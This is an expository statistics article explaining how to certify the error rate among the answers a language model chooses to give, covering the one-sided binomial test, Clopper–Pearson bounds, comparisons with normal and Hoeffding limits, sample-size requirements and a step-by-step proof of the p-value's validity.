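# Certifying the error rate among the answers a language model chooses to give: the binomial test, its proof and its limits

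## What does it mean to certify the answers a system chooses to give?

In selective question answering, a system answers some questions and abstains on the rest. The systems discussed here are built on language models, which produce fluent wrong answers, often in a confident tone. Withholding doubtful answers lowers the error rate among the answers given, but doesn't show how low that rate is. A hospital that can tolerate one wrong answer in ten, but not two, needs evidence that the error rate is low enough. A certificate is a statement, at a confidence level fixed in advance, that the error rate among the answers the system gives is below a stated target. It is based on a one-sided binomial test, which uses the number of answers the system gave on a set of questions with known answers and the number of those answers that were wrong.

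### One question, from arrival to answer

Suppose a user asks "Which enzyme does aspirin inhibit?" and a language model drafts the answer "cyclooxygenase". Separate software computes the draft's uncertainty score, a number that should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. To compute one popular score, semantic entropy, the software samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. If every sample means "cyclooxygenase", the score is zero. If the score is at or below a chosen threshold, the system shows the user the answer. Otherwise it abstains, and perhaps passes the question to a person.

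The *acceptance rule* is the procedure that turns a question into "accept" or "abstain". It can be more elaborate than one threshold on one score. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. If the model's own answer looks too uncertain, the system retrieves documents and drafts a new answer with their help, and it abstains only if that draft also looks too uncertain. PriceCheck (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which answers competition mathematics problems, has a model solve the problem afresh several times and serves the proposed answer if enough of the new attempts agree with it. Certification doesn't depend on how the rule works internally, but the rule must accept or abstain on every question, and it must do so without using the correct answer.

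*Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers. *Selective risk*, written R, is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the rule accepts it. If a system always abstains, its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. Ten invented questions, in order of increasing uncertainty, show how coverage and selective risk change with the threshold. Each row gives the result of setting the threshold at that question's score, so that the system answers that question and all those above it.

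| Score = threshold | This answer is | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | right | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.10 | right | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.15 | wrong | 3 | 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 0.25 | right | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.30 | right | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.45 | right | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 7 | 2 | 70% | 29% |
| 0.60 | right | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
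| 0.80 | wrong | 9 | 3 | 90% | 33% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

Coverage rises steadily with the threshold. The error rate rises overall but falls for long stretches, because correct answers dilute earlier mistakes. One confident mistake among three answers is an error rate of 33%, which drops to 17% once three more correct answers are let through. The effect does not depend on these invented numbers. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) also warn, in *Unanimously Wrong*, a study of medical question answering, that letting more questions through can lower the error rate among the answered ones.

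The last column is the *observed* error rate, computed from ten questions. Selective risk is the corresponding rate over the whole population of questions the system might face. It cannot be observed directly, and the difficulty is in inferring it from the observed rate.

### Why a good ranking is not a bound

Researchers often grade uncertainty scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table contains 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the score ranks 19 of them correctly, for a respectable AUROC of 0.79. Suppose the questions get harder, so that each wrong answer in the table appears ten times with the same score. The AUROC is still 0.79, because it doesn't depend on how many right and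 wrong answers there are. But at a threshold of 0.45, the system now gives 15 answers with 10 wrong, up from 6 with 1 wrong. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, states, "Ranking metrics do not choose a threshold."

Lee and colleagues tried two measures of a model's confidence in its mathematics answers: the probability it assigned to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the average log-probability of its written solution. Both ranked answers better than chance, but neither produced a certificate on any of 15 splits of the data, at any target error rate from 0.5% to 2%. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) studied models that translate English into database queries, and scored each query by how often the model's other samples agreed with it. No threshold on that score gave a subset with an error rate of 40% or less, because even the queries with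 the most agreement were wrong too often.

Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question. On 746 questions from the medical benchmark MedQA, all eight answers agreed at the first attempt, but the unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of those questions (13.4%). Agreement is at its maximum on all 746, so no threshold on agreement can separate the 100 from the rest.

One natural remedy is to take some labelled questions and pick the largest threshold at which the observed error rate stays within the target. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) did this with several entropy-based scores in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. When the target was strict, one model, Ministral 8B, had an error rate well above it on new biomedical test questions. They attribute this to mistakes the model makes with very low entropy, which leave too many errors even among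 its most confident answers.

Small samples are a problem as well as poor scores, because they can make a rule look more accurate than it is. In the second row of the table, the system has answered twice without a mistake, but a rule with a true selective risk of 30% would get its first two answers right about half the time. Ten right answers in a row are better evidence, but a rule with a selective risk of 10% would still achieve that 35% of the time. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports zero failures in 22 held-out cases, which gives an upper limit of 13% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and zero in 41, which gives 7%. Searching for the threshold with the best record makes the problem worse, because the search favours thresholds that did well by chance.

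### Two probabilities, one inside the other

To say something about the true rate, the operator sets aside a *calibration set*: n labelled questions that played no part in building the system. The rule accepts m of them, and k of the accepted answers turn out to be wrong. Before looking at these labels the operator chooses two numbers. The *target* α is the largest selective risk the operator will tolerate. The *failure probability* δ is the largest allowed chance of certifying a rule whose selective risk is in fact above α. The goal is then

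P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, this reads: "With probability at least 95% over the draw of the calibration set, the procedure picks a rule that is wrong on at most 10% of the future questions it accepts." The sentence contains two percentages of different kinds, and it is easy to run them together. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, a method for deciding when to show a language model's single answer, write the goal so that both are visible:

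Pr( Pr(answer wrong | uncertainty ≤ t) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is R, the probability that the rule's accepted answer to a new question is wrong, where the question is drawn from the population and we condition on the rule accepting the answer. For a given threshold t, R is a fixed number that is unknown but not random, and it does not depend on the calibration set.

The outer probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. A different draw of questions would have produced different counts, and perhaps a different threshold and so a different R. If a thousand hospitals installed the same system, faced the same population of questions and each collected their own calibration set, then with δ = 0.05 we should expect no more than 50 of them to certify a rule whose selective risk exceeds 10%. The others would certify a safe rule or no rule at all. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos,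 Bates and colleagues, 2021), the framework that PriceCheck and several similar systems build on, counts certifying no rule as meeting the guarantee. A hospital that does certify a rule cannot tell from its own data whether that rule's selective risk exceeds 10%.

The operator has to choose α and δ separately. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes a false certificate less likely, but the certified rule may still be wrong on one accepted answer in ten. To get fewer wrong answers, the operator has to lower α.

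### A test in which rejection is good news

Certification uses a hypothesis test, which starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that the tester provisionally assumes is true and rejects only if the data would be very surprising under it. In a typical drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing. For certification, Angelopoulos and colleagues take the null hypothesis to be that the rule is unsafe (R > α), so rejecting it certifies the rule.

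The test's null hypothesis is that the rule for choosing when to answer has too high an error rate among the answers given. Medical statisticians take a similar approach when they want to show that a cheaper treatment is acceptable. Their null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a tolerable margin. In both settings, the burden of proof is on those who want to show that the new treatment or the rule is acceptable. If there is too little data, the test does not reject the null hypothesis and the rule is not certified.

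The *p-value* measures how surprising the data are. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), written for the American Statistical Association, defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. Here the summary is k, the number of wrong answers among the m accepted ones. "More extreme" means fewer errors, because fewer errors are stronger evidence against the claim that the rule is unsafe.

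The easiest case has no errors at all. Say the target is 10% and the system gave 30 answers on the calibration set, all of them right. If each answer had been wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others, a clean run of 30 would have had probability 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.042. That is the p-value. It is below δ = 0.05, so the test rejects the null hypothesis and the rule gets its certificate. Ten clean answers give a p-value of 0.35, and no certificate. (When k is above zero the p-value is a sum of such terms.)

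The p-value of 0.042 is the probability of a record this clean from a rule whose error rate is exactly at the limit. People misread it as the probability that the rule is unsafe, but calculating that would require a prior belief about how common unsafe rules are. People also misread a large p-value as showing that a rule is bad. The rule with ten clean answers may well be perfect, but ten answers are too few to show it.

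The p-value is valid, or super-uniform, meaning that when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any level t with probability at most t. Setting t = δ gives the guarantee we want. If an operator tests a single rule and certifies it only when its p-value is at most δ, the probability of certifying an unsafe rule is at most δ. Testing many thresholds on the same data makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance, so it requires a correction. The argument does not depend on the quality of the uncertainty score. As Wang and colleagues note in their medical study, the system certifies fewer answers with a poor score, but the bound still holds.

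### From the reject option to language models

The idea of a classifier that may decline to classify is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which followed a 1957 paper by the same author, described a pattern recognition rule that rejects an input when the probability of its most probable class is below a threshold. For a given error rate, this rule rejects as few inputs as possible, but it requires the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

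El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave selective classification its name and studied what a learner can achieve from a finite sample. They concentrated on the case where a perfect classifier exists and the learner has to find it. They showed that even for simple linear classifiers, there are populations of inputs on which a learner must reject everything to guarantee zero risk. Tolerating some risk α above zero avoids this problem.

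*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought the problem close to its current form. Earlier work on neural networks had mostly asked the user to set one penalty for a mistake and another for an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv thought such penalties hard to justify in many applications, such as when an autopilot hands back control, and let the user name a risk target instead. Their method uses labelled examples to choose a confidence threshold for an already trained network. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, the network answered for almost 60% of the images, and the method guaranteed, with probability 99.9%, that the right label would be missing from its top five guesses in at most 2% of those answers.

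*Learn then Test*, a 2021 preprint published in *The Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025, recast the choice of a threshold, or of any other setting, as a set of hypothesis tests. Previous methods in the same statistical tradition required the risk to move in only one direction as the threshold increased, and the table of ten questions shows why selective risk may not. Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped that requirement. For selective classification, they used the exact binomial p-value and tried it on ImageNet with 5,000 calibration images, a target of 15% and a failure probability of 10%.

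Researchers began applying such guarantees to language models in about 2023. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) recounts that the early work mostly produced sets of answers. *Conformal Language Modeling*, for instance, returns several candidate responses and guarantees that, with high probability, at least one is acceptable, but the reader must work out which one. In 2025, COIN applied the guarantee to a single answer that the system either shows or withholds. By 2026, researchers were certifying whole pipelines this way, including BalanceRAG, which has a retrieval step, and PriceCheck, which uses repeated solutions.

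## How is the binomial p-value computed, and how much data does it need?

The test requires a single acceptance rule with a fixed threshold and a calibration set that was not used to choose that threshold. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* chose its thresholds on one set of questions, froze them, and computed the evidence on a separate set. The test then takes four steps.

1. Run the system on the n calibration questions and count the answers it gives. This is m.
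2. Grade those answers and count the wrong ones. This is k.
3. Compute p = P(Bin(m, α) ≤ k), where Bin(m, α) is the number of errors in m independent answers that are each wrong with probability α.
4. Certify the rule if p ≤ δ.

If the rule accepted nothing, m is zero and there is no evidence about the error rate, so the operator sets p to 1 and issues no certificate. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) includes this convention in its test. Angelopoulos and colleagues were more cautious in their ImageNet experiment and dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 images.

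Written out, the p-value is a sum with one term for each possible number of errors from 0 up to k:

p = Σ C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j), for j = 0, 1, …, k.

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m answers are wrong. The rest of the term is the probability that those j answers are wrong and the others are right.

### Fifty answers, worked by hand

Suppose the hospital sets α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, and the system answers 50 of the calibration questions.

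- With no errors, p = 0.9^50 = 0.0052.
- With one error, add 50 × 0.1 × 0.9^49 = 0.0286, which gives p = 0.0338.
- With two errors, add 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9^48 = 0.0779, which gives p = 0.1117. (There are 1,225 ways to pick two answers out of 50.)

So the rule is certified if it makes zero errors or one in 50 answers, but not if it makes two. Two errors is an observed error rate of 4%, less than half the 10% target, but a rule that is wrong one time in ten would make two or fewer errors in 50 answers about one time in nine. That is too often for two errors to be strong evidence that the rule's true error rate is below 10%.

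Before it sees any grades, the hospital also has to decide how much data to collect. Suppose it plans to check after 29 accepted answers and pass the rule if there are no errors. If the rule fails, the hospital will continue to 46 answers and pass it if there is at most one error in total. A rule with a selective risk of exactly 10% passes the first check with probability 4.7%, and fails the first but passes the second with probability 2.5%. The total is 7.2%, above the 5% the hospital meant to allow, and every further check would add to it.

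### How often does a good rule pass?

The *power* of the test is the probability that it certifies a rule that really is safe. Take a rule with a true selective risk of 2%, five times better than the target. With 50 accepted answers it needs zero errors or one, and the probability of that is

0.98^50 + 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49 ≈ 0.74.

The test therefore fails to certify this excellent rule about a quarter of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other true risks and larger samples, again with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

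| Accepted answers (m) | Most errors allowed | Passes if R = 2% | Passes if R = 5% | Passes if R = 8% | Passes if R = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 74% | 28% | 8% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 4 | 95% | 44% | 9% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 12 | over 99% | 80% | 18% | 3.2% |

The amount of data needed depends mostly on the gap between the rule's true risk and the target. Two hundred accepted answers are plenty for a rule with a true risk of 2% and reasonable for one at 5%, but nearly useless for one at 8%. A rule at 8% would need around 1,300 to pass four times in five. An operator whose rule only just meets the target will probably not get a certificate without switching to a stricter rule.

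The last column gives the chance of falsely certifying a rule whose true error rate equals the limit. It is below the permitted 5% because the number of errors allowed must be a whole number. With 50 answers, allowing one error gives a 3.4% chance of a false certificate, and allowing two would raise it to 11%.

Because the number of errors allowed must be a whole number, a little more data can make a certificate less likely, though larger increases make it more likely. With 29 accepted answers the test allows no errors, and a rule with a 2% risk passes 56% of the time. With 45 it still allows none, and the same rule passes only 40% of the time because it has more chances to make an error. With 46 the test allows one error, and the rule passes 77% of the time.

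### From a test to a bound

The test gives a yes or no for one target. A hospital that saw one error in 50 may also want to know the smallest target it could have certified. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) shows how to compute confidence limits for a proportion and includes charts for reading them off and planning sample size. Certification needs only the upper limit.

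The Clopper–Pearson bound, U, is the error rate r at which the probability of k or fewer errors in m answers, P(Bin(m, r) ≤ k), equals δ. This probability falls as r rises, so at any error rate above U, a record of k or fewer errors would have a probability below δ. Wang and colleagues, who use this bound in COIN, point out that software can find U by binary search because the probability changes in only one direction.

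The p-value is the height of the same curve at r = α. The curve falls as r increases and equals δ at r = U, so p ≤ δ exactly when U ≤ α. In the 50-answer example, the rule passes with one error, which gives a bound of about 9.1% against the target of 10%, and fails with two, which raise the bound to 12.1%.

The bound carries more information than the decision because, for a single fixed rule, U is at or above the true selective risk with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the operator's target. The hospital with one error in 50 can therefore report 9.1% instead of 10% without using any more of its δ.

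Most software computes U from the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

U = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, m − k).

The value of r at which P(Bin(m, r) ≤ k) equals δ is a quantile of a beta distribution. If we draw m random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, each lands at or below r with probability r, so the number that do follows the Bin(m, r) distribution. That number is k or less exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest draw is above r. The (k + 1)th smallest draw follows the Beta(k + 1, m − k) distribution, so P(Bin(m, r) ≤ k) is the probability that this beta variable exceeds r. When that probability is δ, r is the 1 − δ quantile.

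In Python's SciPy, the call for one error in 50 is `beta.ppf(0.95, 2, 49)`. The equivalent function in R is `qbeta`. If every accepted answer was wrong, the formula is undefined and U is 1. If none was wrong, the formula reduces to U = 1 − δ^(1/m), which gives the limits of 13% and 7% mentioned earlier for 22 and 41 cases with no errors.

### Why not use a simpler formula?

Two shortcuts are common. One treats the observed error rate as if it followed a normal distribution and adds 1.645 estimated standard errors to it, for a one-sided 95% limit. The other uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities, which gives the upper limit

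k/m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

For 50 accepted answers and δ = 0.05, the three limits are far apart.

| Errors in 50 | Clopper–Pearson | Normal approximation | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 0% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 5.3% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 8.6% | 21.3% |

The normal approximation sets the upper limit on the error rate too low, which can lead to certifying an unsafe system. After 50 right answers and no errors, its limit is zero, as though the system could never make a mistake. Course notes from MIT show that as the true rate shrinks toward zero, so does the probability that the interval contains it. The limit is also too low when there are a few errors. With two errors in 50, it is 8.6%, so the hospital would issue a certificate against its 10% target. But a rule with a true risk of exactly 10% produces two errors or fewer 11% of the time, which is more than double the failure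 probability the hospital had set. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls the normal recipe a relic of times when computing power was scarce.

Hoeffding's limit is safe but wasteful. With one error in 50 it is 19.3%, about twice the exact bound, and it would refuse a certificate even after a clean record. Could it ever come out lower than Clopper–Pearson? For right-or-wrong answers it can't, and Langford's derivation shows why. For any error rate r above the observed rate k/m,

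P(Bin(m, r) ≤ k) ≤ exp(−m · KL(k/m ‖ r)) ≤ exp(−2m (r − k/m)²).

Here KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two error rates are. The left-hand side is the exact curve that defines U. The first inequality is Chernoff's bound, and the second replaces the relative entropy with a smaller and simpler quantity. Hoeffding's limit is the value of r at which the right-hand side equals δ. The exact probability is at most δ at that value, and it falls as r increases, so it reaches δ there or earlier and U can't be larger than Hoeffding's limit. Setting the middle expression equal to δ instead gives a limit of 11.0% for one error in 50, so most of the gap between Hoeffding's limit and U comes from the second inequality.

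How much the looseness of Hoeffding's bound matters depends on the error rate. In Langford's example, with 38 errors in 100, the two-sided 90% interval is 0.30 to 0.47 by the exact method and 0.26 to 0.50 by Hoeffding's. Few people would make a different decision because of that difference. The gap is much larger relative to the error rate when there are almost no errors, which is the result anyone certifying a system hopes for.

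In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) compared three bounds using the same data and candidate thresholds. The experiment covered seven small open language models solving school mathematics problems, each with three kinds of confidence signal, for 21 combinations. The rules certified with Clopper–Pearson covered 21% of solutions on average, counting runs that certified nothing as zero. The average was 16% with Hoeffding–Bentkus, a sharper relative of Hoeffding's inequality, and 9% with a bound derived from a betting argument. Neither alternative beat Clopper–Pearson on any combination. Balaji also cites a theorem by Karlin and Rubin, which shows that no other test based on the error count has more power at the same false-certificate rate, unless it adds randomness.

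One published result seems to contradict this. Wang and colleagues report that on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the Hoeffding version of COIN generally retained more correct answers than the Clopper–Pearson version. With one 13-billion-parameter model and a target error rate of 25%, the Hoeffding version kept 92% of correct answers and the Clopper–Pearson version kept 79%. On the same calibration data, the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound never lets through fewer answers than the Hoeffding bound, so the result probably comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues score a trial as zero whenever the error rate on the test questions exceeds the target. The Clopper–Pearson version picks thresholds that bring the error rate closer to the target, so an unlucky test set pushes more of its trials over.

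Hoeffding-type bounds are useful when a grader gives partial credit. If an answer can be 0.3 wrong, the number of errors isn't binomial and the exact test no longer applies. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value for such losses. Part of its formula is the binomial tail multiplied by e, about 2.7. For right-or-wrong losses, they drop the multiplier and use the exact tail.

The exact test is also conservative, in that the real chance of a false certificate is usually somewhat below δ, as in the last column of the power table. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) weighs this conservatism against the benefit that the confidence never drops below the stated level, and notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. The conservatism seems acceptable here because a certificate has to hold in the worst case.

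### The smallest sample that can pass

A record with no errors gives the lowest p-value that m answers can produce. That sets a floor on the sample size. The p-value of a clean record is (1 − α)^m, and it has to be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives m ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

The table gives the result for δ = 0.05, rounded up, next to the number that Hoeffding's inequality would require, also with zero errors.

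| Target α | Fewest accepted answers, exact test | Fewest accepted answers, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

The exact test needs a minimum of about 3/α answers to certify a target error rate α, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. Cutting the target tenfold therefore requires ten times as many answers. Hoeffding's bound requires a hundred times as many, because its margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers. At a target of 0.1%, certification is a large grading project with the exact test and practically impossible with Hoeffding's bound.

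Raising the confidence level, by contrast, requires little extra data. For a 10% target, cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises the floor from 29 to 44, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it only to 66. The floor grows with the logarithm of 1/δ but in proportion to 1/α, so accepting a weaker confidence level does rather little to reduce the data an operator needs.

These minimums apply only when the rule makes no errors. At α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a rule with one error needs 46 accepted answers to pass, with two it needs 61, with three 76 and with four 89. A system that keeps making errors at half the target rate will pass once it has answered enough questions. For example, five errors in 100 answers narrowly fail, with p = 0.058, while six in 120 pass, with p = 0.038.

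Testing several thresholds on the same data further raises the minimum number of accepted answers, because each threshold must then pass at a stricter level than δ. In an appendix to their Tail-CRC paper, Chen and Li calculate this minimum for ten thresholds and δ = 0.1, testing each threshold at 0.01. Even with no errors, a certificate then requires at least 44 accepted answers for a target error rate of 10%, 29 for 15%, 21 for 20% and 13 for 30%. Chen and Li stress that reaching these counts is necessary but doesn't guarantee a certificate. Balaji divides the same δ among 20 thresholds, which raises the minimum for a 10% target to 51 with no errors, and to about 195 if errors occur at half the target rate.

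### Accepted answers are what count

The formula for p contains m, k and α, but not n, the size of the calibration set. The questions on which the system abstained give no information about how often it is wrong when it answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) state that if the questions are independent draws from one population, then once m is known, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution that depends only on m and the selective risk R.

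So a large calibration set can provide very little evidence if the system answers few of its questions. Suppose one hospital collects 1,000 questions and its cautious rule answers 30 of them, all correctly. Another collects 60 questions and its rule answers 48, also all correctly. The upper bound on the error rate is 9.5% for the first hospital and 6.1% for the second. The size of a calibration set is nearly uninformative without the number of questions the system answered.

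The number of calibration questions, n, limits the number of accepted answers, m. If the system gives an answer with probability c, the rule will accept roughly c × n questions, though the exact number varies by chance. To be fairly sure of 50 accepted answers at 25% coverage, an operator needs about 250 questions, because 200 would yield fewer than 50 nearly half the time.

Coverage is limited when the system's overall error rate μ is above the target α. Even a perfect uncertainty score can only move mistakes into the rejected group, and at most 100% of that group can be wrong. If the rule accepts a share c of questions with a risk of at most α, then μ ≤ αc + (1 − c), so c ≤ (1 − μ)/(1 − α). *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) derives this limit and applies it to models that pick out names of people and places in text. With a target of 10%, a 72-billion-parameter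 model with an overall risk of 24% must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs, and a 3-billion-parameter model with a risk of 42% must abstain on at least 35.6%, however large the calibration set is.

Real scores are far from perfect, which makes certification even harder. One of Balaji's models was wrong on about 9% of problems and had 74 calibration problems. With 20 cutoffs, certifying even a 9% target error rate required at least 58 accepted solutions with no errors among them. The calibration set held about seven wrong solutions, and all of them would have had to be among the 16 lowest-scored. But the score ranked a correct solution above a wrong one only about 60% of the time.

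Simulations by Balaji suggest how many problems are enough. They assume a model that is wrong 16% of the time, a target error rate of 12% and δ = 0.1, and test a series of thresholds in a fixed order. With a score whose AUROC is 0.76, most calibration sets of about 200 problems yield a certificate, and from about 500 problems the certified rule accepts half of the solutions on average. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems aren't enough for the rule to accept half. A better score lets the rule accept more answers before errors accumulate, so improving the score can help more than using a much larger calibration set.

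When the rule is fixed in advance, the calculation doesn't use the grades of rejected answers, so nobody has to grade them. The operator can run the system on a large pool of ungraded questions, which takes only computing time, and pay experts to grade just the answers that the rule accepts. The operator may also keep drawing questions until the rule has accepted a number chosen beforehand, say 100, provided that the decision to stop doesn't depend on how many of those answers were wrong.

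## Why is the p-value valid?

The guarantee depends on the p-value being super-uniform, meaning that P(p ≤ t) ≤ t for every level t whenever R ≥ α. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains this by comparing the p-value with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under the null hypothesis, small p-values occur no more often than small uniform numbers would.

The property needs a proof because the system makes errors at an unknown rate R, while the operator computes the p-value with α. The proof must show that using α in place of R doesn't make small p-values more likely for an unsafe rule than the property allows.

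For a fixed number m of accepted answers, let F(j; q) be the probability of j or fewer errors when each answer is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. The p-value is F(k; α), where k is the number of errors the hospital observed.

### Step 1: given m, the error count is binomial

On each calibration question the system abstains, answers correctly or answers wrongly. If its coverage over the whole population is c, these outcomes have probabilities 1 − c, c(1 − R) and cR.

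Pick any m of the n calibration questions, and any k of those m. Because the questions are independent, the probability that the rule accepts exactly those m questions and the system gets exactly those k wrong is a product:

(cR)^k × (c(1 − R))^(m − k) × (1 − c)^(n − m).

The probability that the rule accepts exactly those m questions, whatever their grades, is c^m × (1 − c)^(n − m). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of that pattern of errors, given which questions the rule accepted:

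R^k × (1 − R)^(m − k).

Both n and the coverage c have cancelled, so neither appears in the formula for the p-value. The result is the same whichever m questions the rule accepted, so it still holds if we know only how many there were. There are C(m, k) ways to choose which k of the m answers are wrong, so k follows the Bin(m, R) distribution.

The proof assumes that the calibration questions are independent, so we can multiply the probabilities, and identically distributed, so c and R are the same in every factor. It also assumes that the rule is fixed, so whether it accepts one question doesn't depend on the others. The system may use randomness, for example by sampling several answers to compute semantic entropy, if it samples afresh for each question.

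Independence fails in some ordinary uses of language models. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) note in *Conformal Language Modeling* that their i.i.d. assumption excludes conversations in which each prompt depends on the last. The requirement of a fixed rule can be relaxed somewhat. Balaji proves that the count stays binomial when the threshold is the calibration score at a rank chosen in advance, provided the count excludes the answer at the threshold.

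The accepted questions don't have to be equally hard. Suppose half of them are routine, with a 2% error rate, and half are obscure, with an 18% error rate. The answer to a random question from this mixture is wrong with probability 10%. Because each question is drawn independently from the same mixture, the number of errors in 50 answers follows Bin(50, 0.10), just as it would if every question had a 10% error rate.

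### Step 2: a higher error rate makes small counts rarer

The second step compares the distribution that produced the errors, Bin(m, R), with the one in the p-value formula, Bin(m, α). If R ≥ α, then for every j

F(j; R) ≤ F(j; α).

In other words, Bin(m, R) stochastically dominates Bin(m, α). *Stochastic ordering of classical discrete distributions* (Klenke and Mattner, 2009) defines this to mean that, for every x, the dominating distribution gives at least as much probability to results of x or more. This step assumes only the null hypothesis, R ≥ α.

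The simplest proof that Klenke and Mattner know of is a coupling. We draw m random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, one for each answer, and count an answer as wrong at a given error rate if its number is at most that rate. For example, if the first five numbers are 0.03, 0.12, 0.47, 0.81 and 0.09, two of the five answers are wrong at a rate of 0.10, and the answer with 0.12 is also wrong at a rate of 0.15. Raising the rate can add errors but can't remove any, so if R is at least α, the count at rate R is always at least the count at rate α. Whenever the count at rate R is j or less, the count at rate α is too, so the probability of j or fewer errors is no higher at rate R than at rate α.

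The inequality compares two probabilities, each of which depends on only one of the counts, so it doesn't matter that the hospital's data contain no such random numbers or that the two counts never occur together in reality. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) describes coupling as a way of putting two unrelated random variables into one probability space to make them easier to compare. It also states the converse, that whenever one variable dominates another, such a coupling exists.

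Calculus gives the same result, along with the speed at which the probability falls. When the error rate q changes, the probability of exactly j errors changes at the rate

m × [P(Bin(m − 1, q) = j − 1) − P(Bin(m − 1, q) = j)].

Now add these up for j = 0, 1, …, k. The negative part of each line cancels the positive part of the next, and only one term survives:

dF(k; q)/dq = −m × P(Bin(m − 1, q) = k).

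Klenke and Mattner derive this formula for the derivative as a step towards a harder result. The right-hand side is never positive, so F(k; q) never rises as q increases. We can also see the reason for the formula's form from the random numbers. As the cut-off moves up past q, the count goes from k to k + 1 when one of the m numbers lies at the cut-off and exactly k of the other m − 1 lie below it. With 50 answers, k = 1 and q = 0.10, the derivative is about −1.56, so a small increase in the error rate lowers the chance of one error or fewer by about 1.56 times that increase.

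The link with the beta distribution that gave the formula for U also gives another way to prove this. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) writes the probability of at least k errors as the integral of a beta density from 0 to q, and this integral cannot decrease as q increases.

Showing that a worse rule makes more errors *on average* would not be enough, because certificates depend on unusually good records. For example, 100 answers at a 6% error rate contain six errors on average, and 10 answers at 50% contain five, yet a record with no errors is about twice as likely for the 100 answers (0.21%) as for the 10 (0.10%). Klenke and Mattner give the exact condition for one binomial distribution to dominate another when the numbers of answers differ, and it is stricter than a comparison of averages. The proof holds m fixed until the end because, with m fixed, comparing the error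 rates is enough.

### Step 3: the computed p-value is never too small

Since the inequality F(j; α) ≥ F(j; R) holds for every j, it holds for the count the hospital actually observed:

p = F(k; α) ≥ F(k; R).

The right-hand side is the p-value the hospital would compute if it knew the true error rate, R, and used it in place of the target rate, α. For example, if α is 10% and R is 15%, one error in 50 answers gives p = 0.0338 using α and 0.0029 using R.

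The inequality holds on every possible calibration set, not merely on average. So whenever p is at or below t, F(k; R) is at or below t as well, and therefore

P(p ≤ t | m) ≤ P(F(k; R) ≤ t | m).

This step adds no new assumption. The unknown rate R now appears in both the formula and the distribution of k, so the rest of the proof concerns a single binomial distribution.

### Step 4: a distribution function applied to its own variable

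We still have to show that F(k; R) is at or below t with probability at most t. For a continuous variable, the probability is exactly t, by the probability integral transform. An error count is discrete, so the proof has to allow for jumps in F.

Fix t and let k* be the largest count j for which F(j; R) ≤ t. If no count qualifies, F(k; R) can't be at or below t, and the probability is zero. Otherwise, since F never decreases as the count goes up, F(k; R) ≤ t happens exactly when k ≤ k*. The probability of that is, by the definition of F,

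P(k ≤ k* | m) = F(k*; R) ≤ t.

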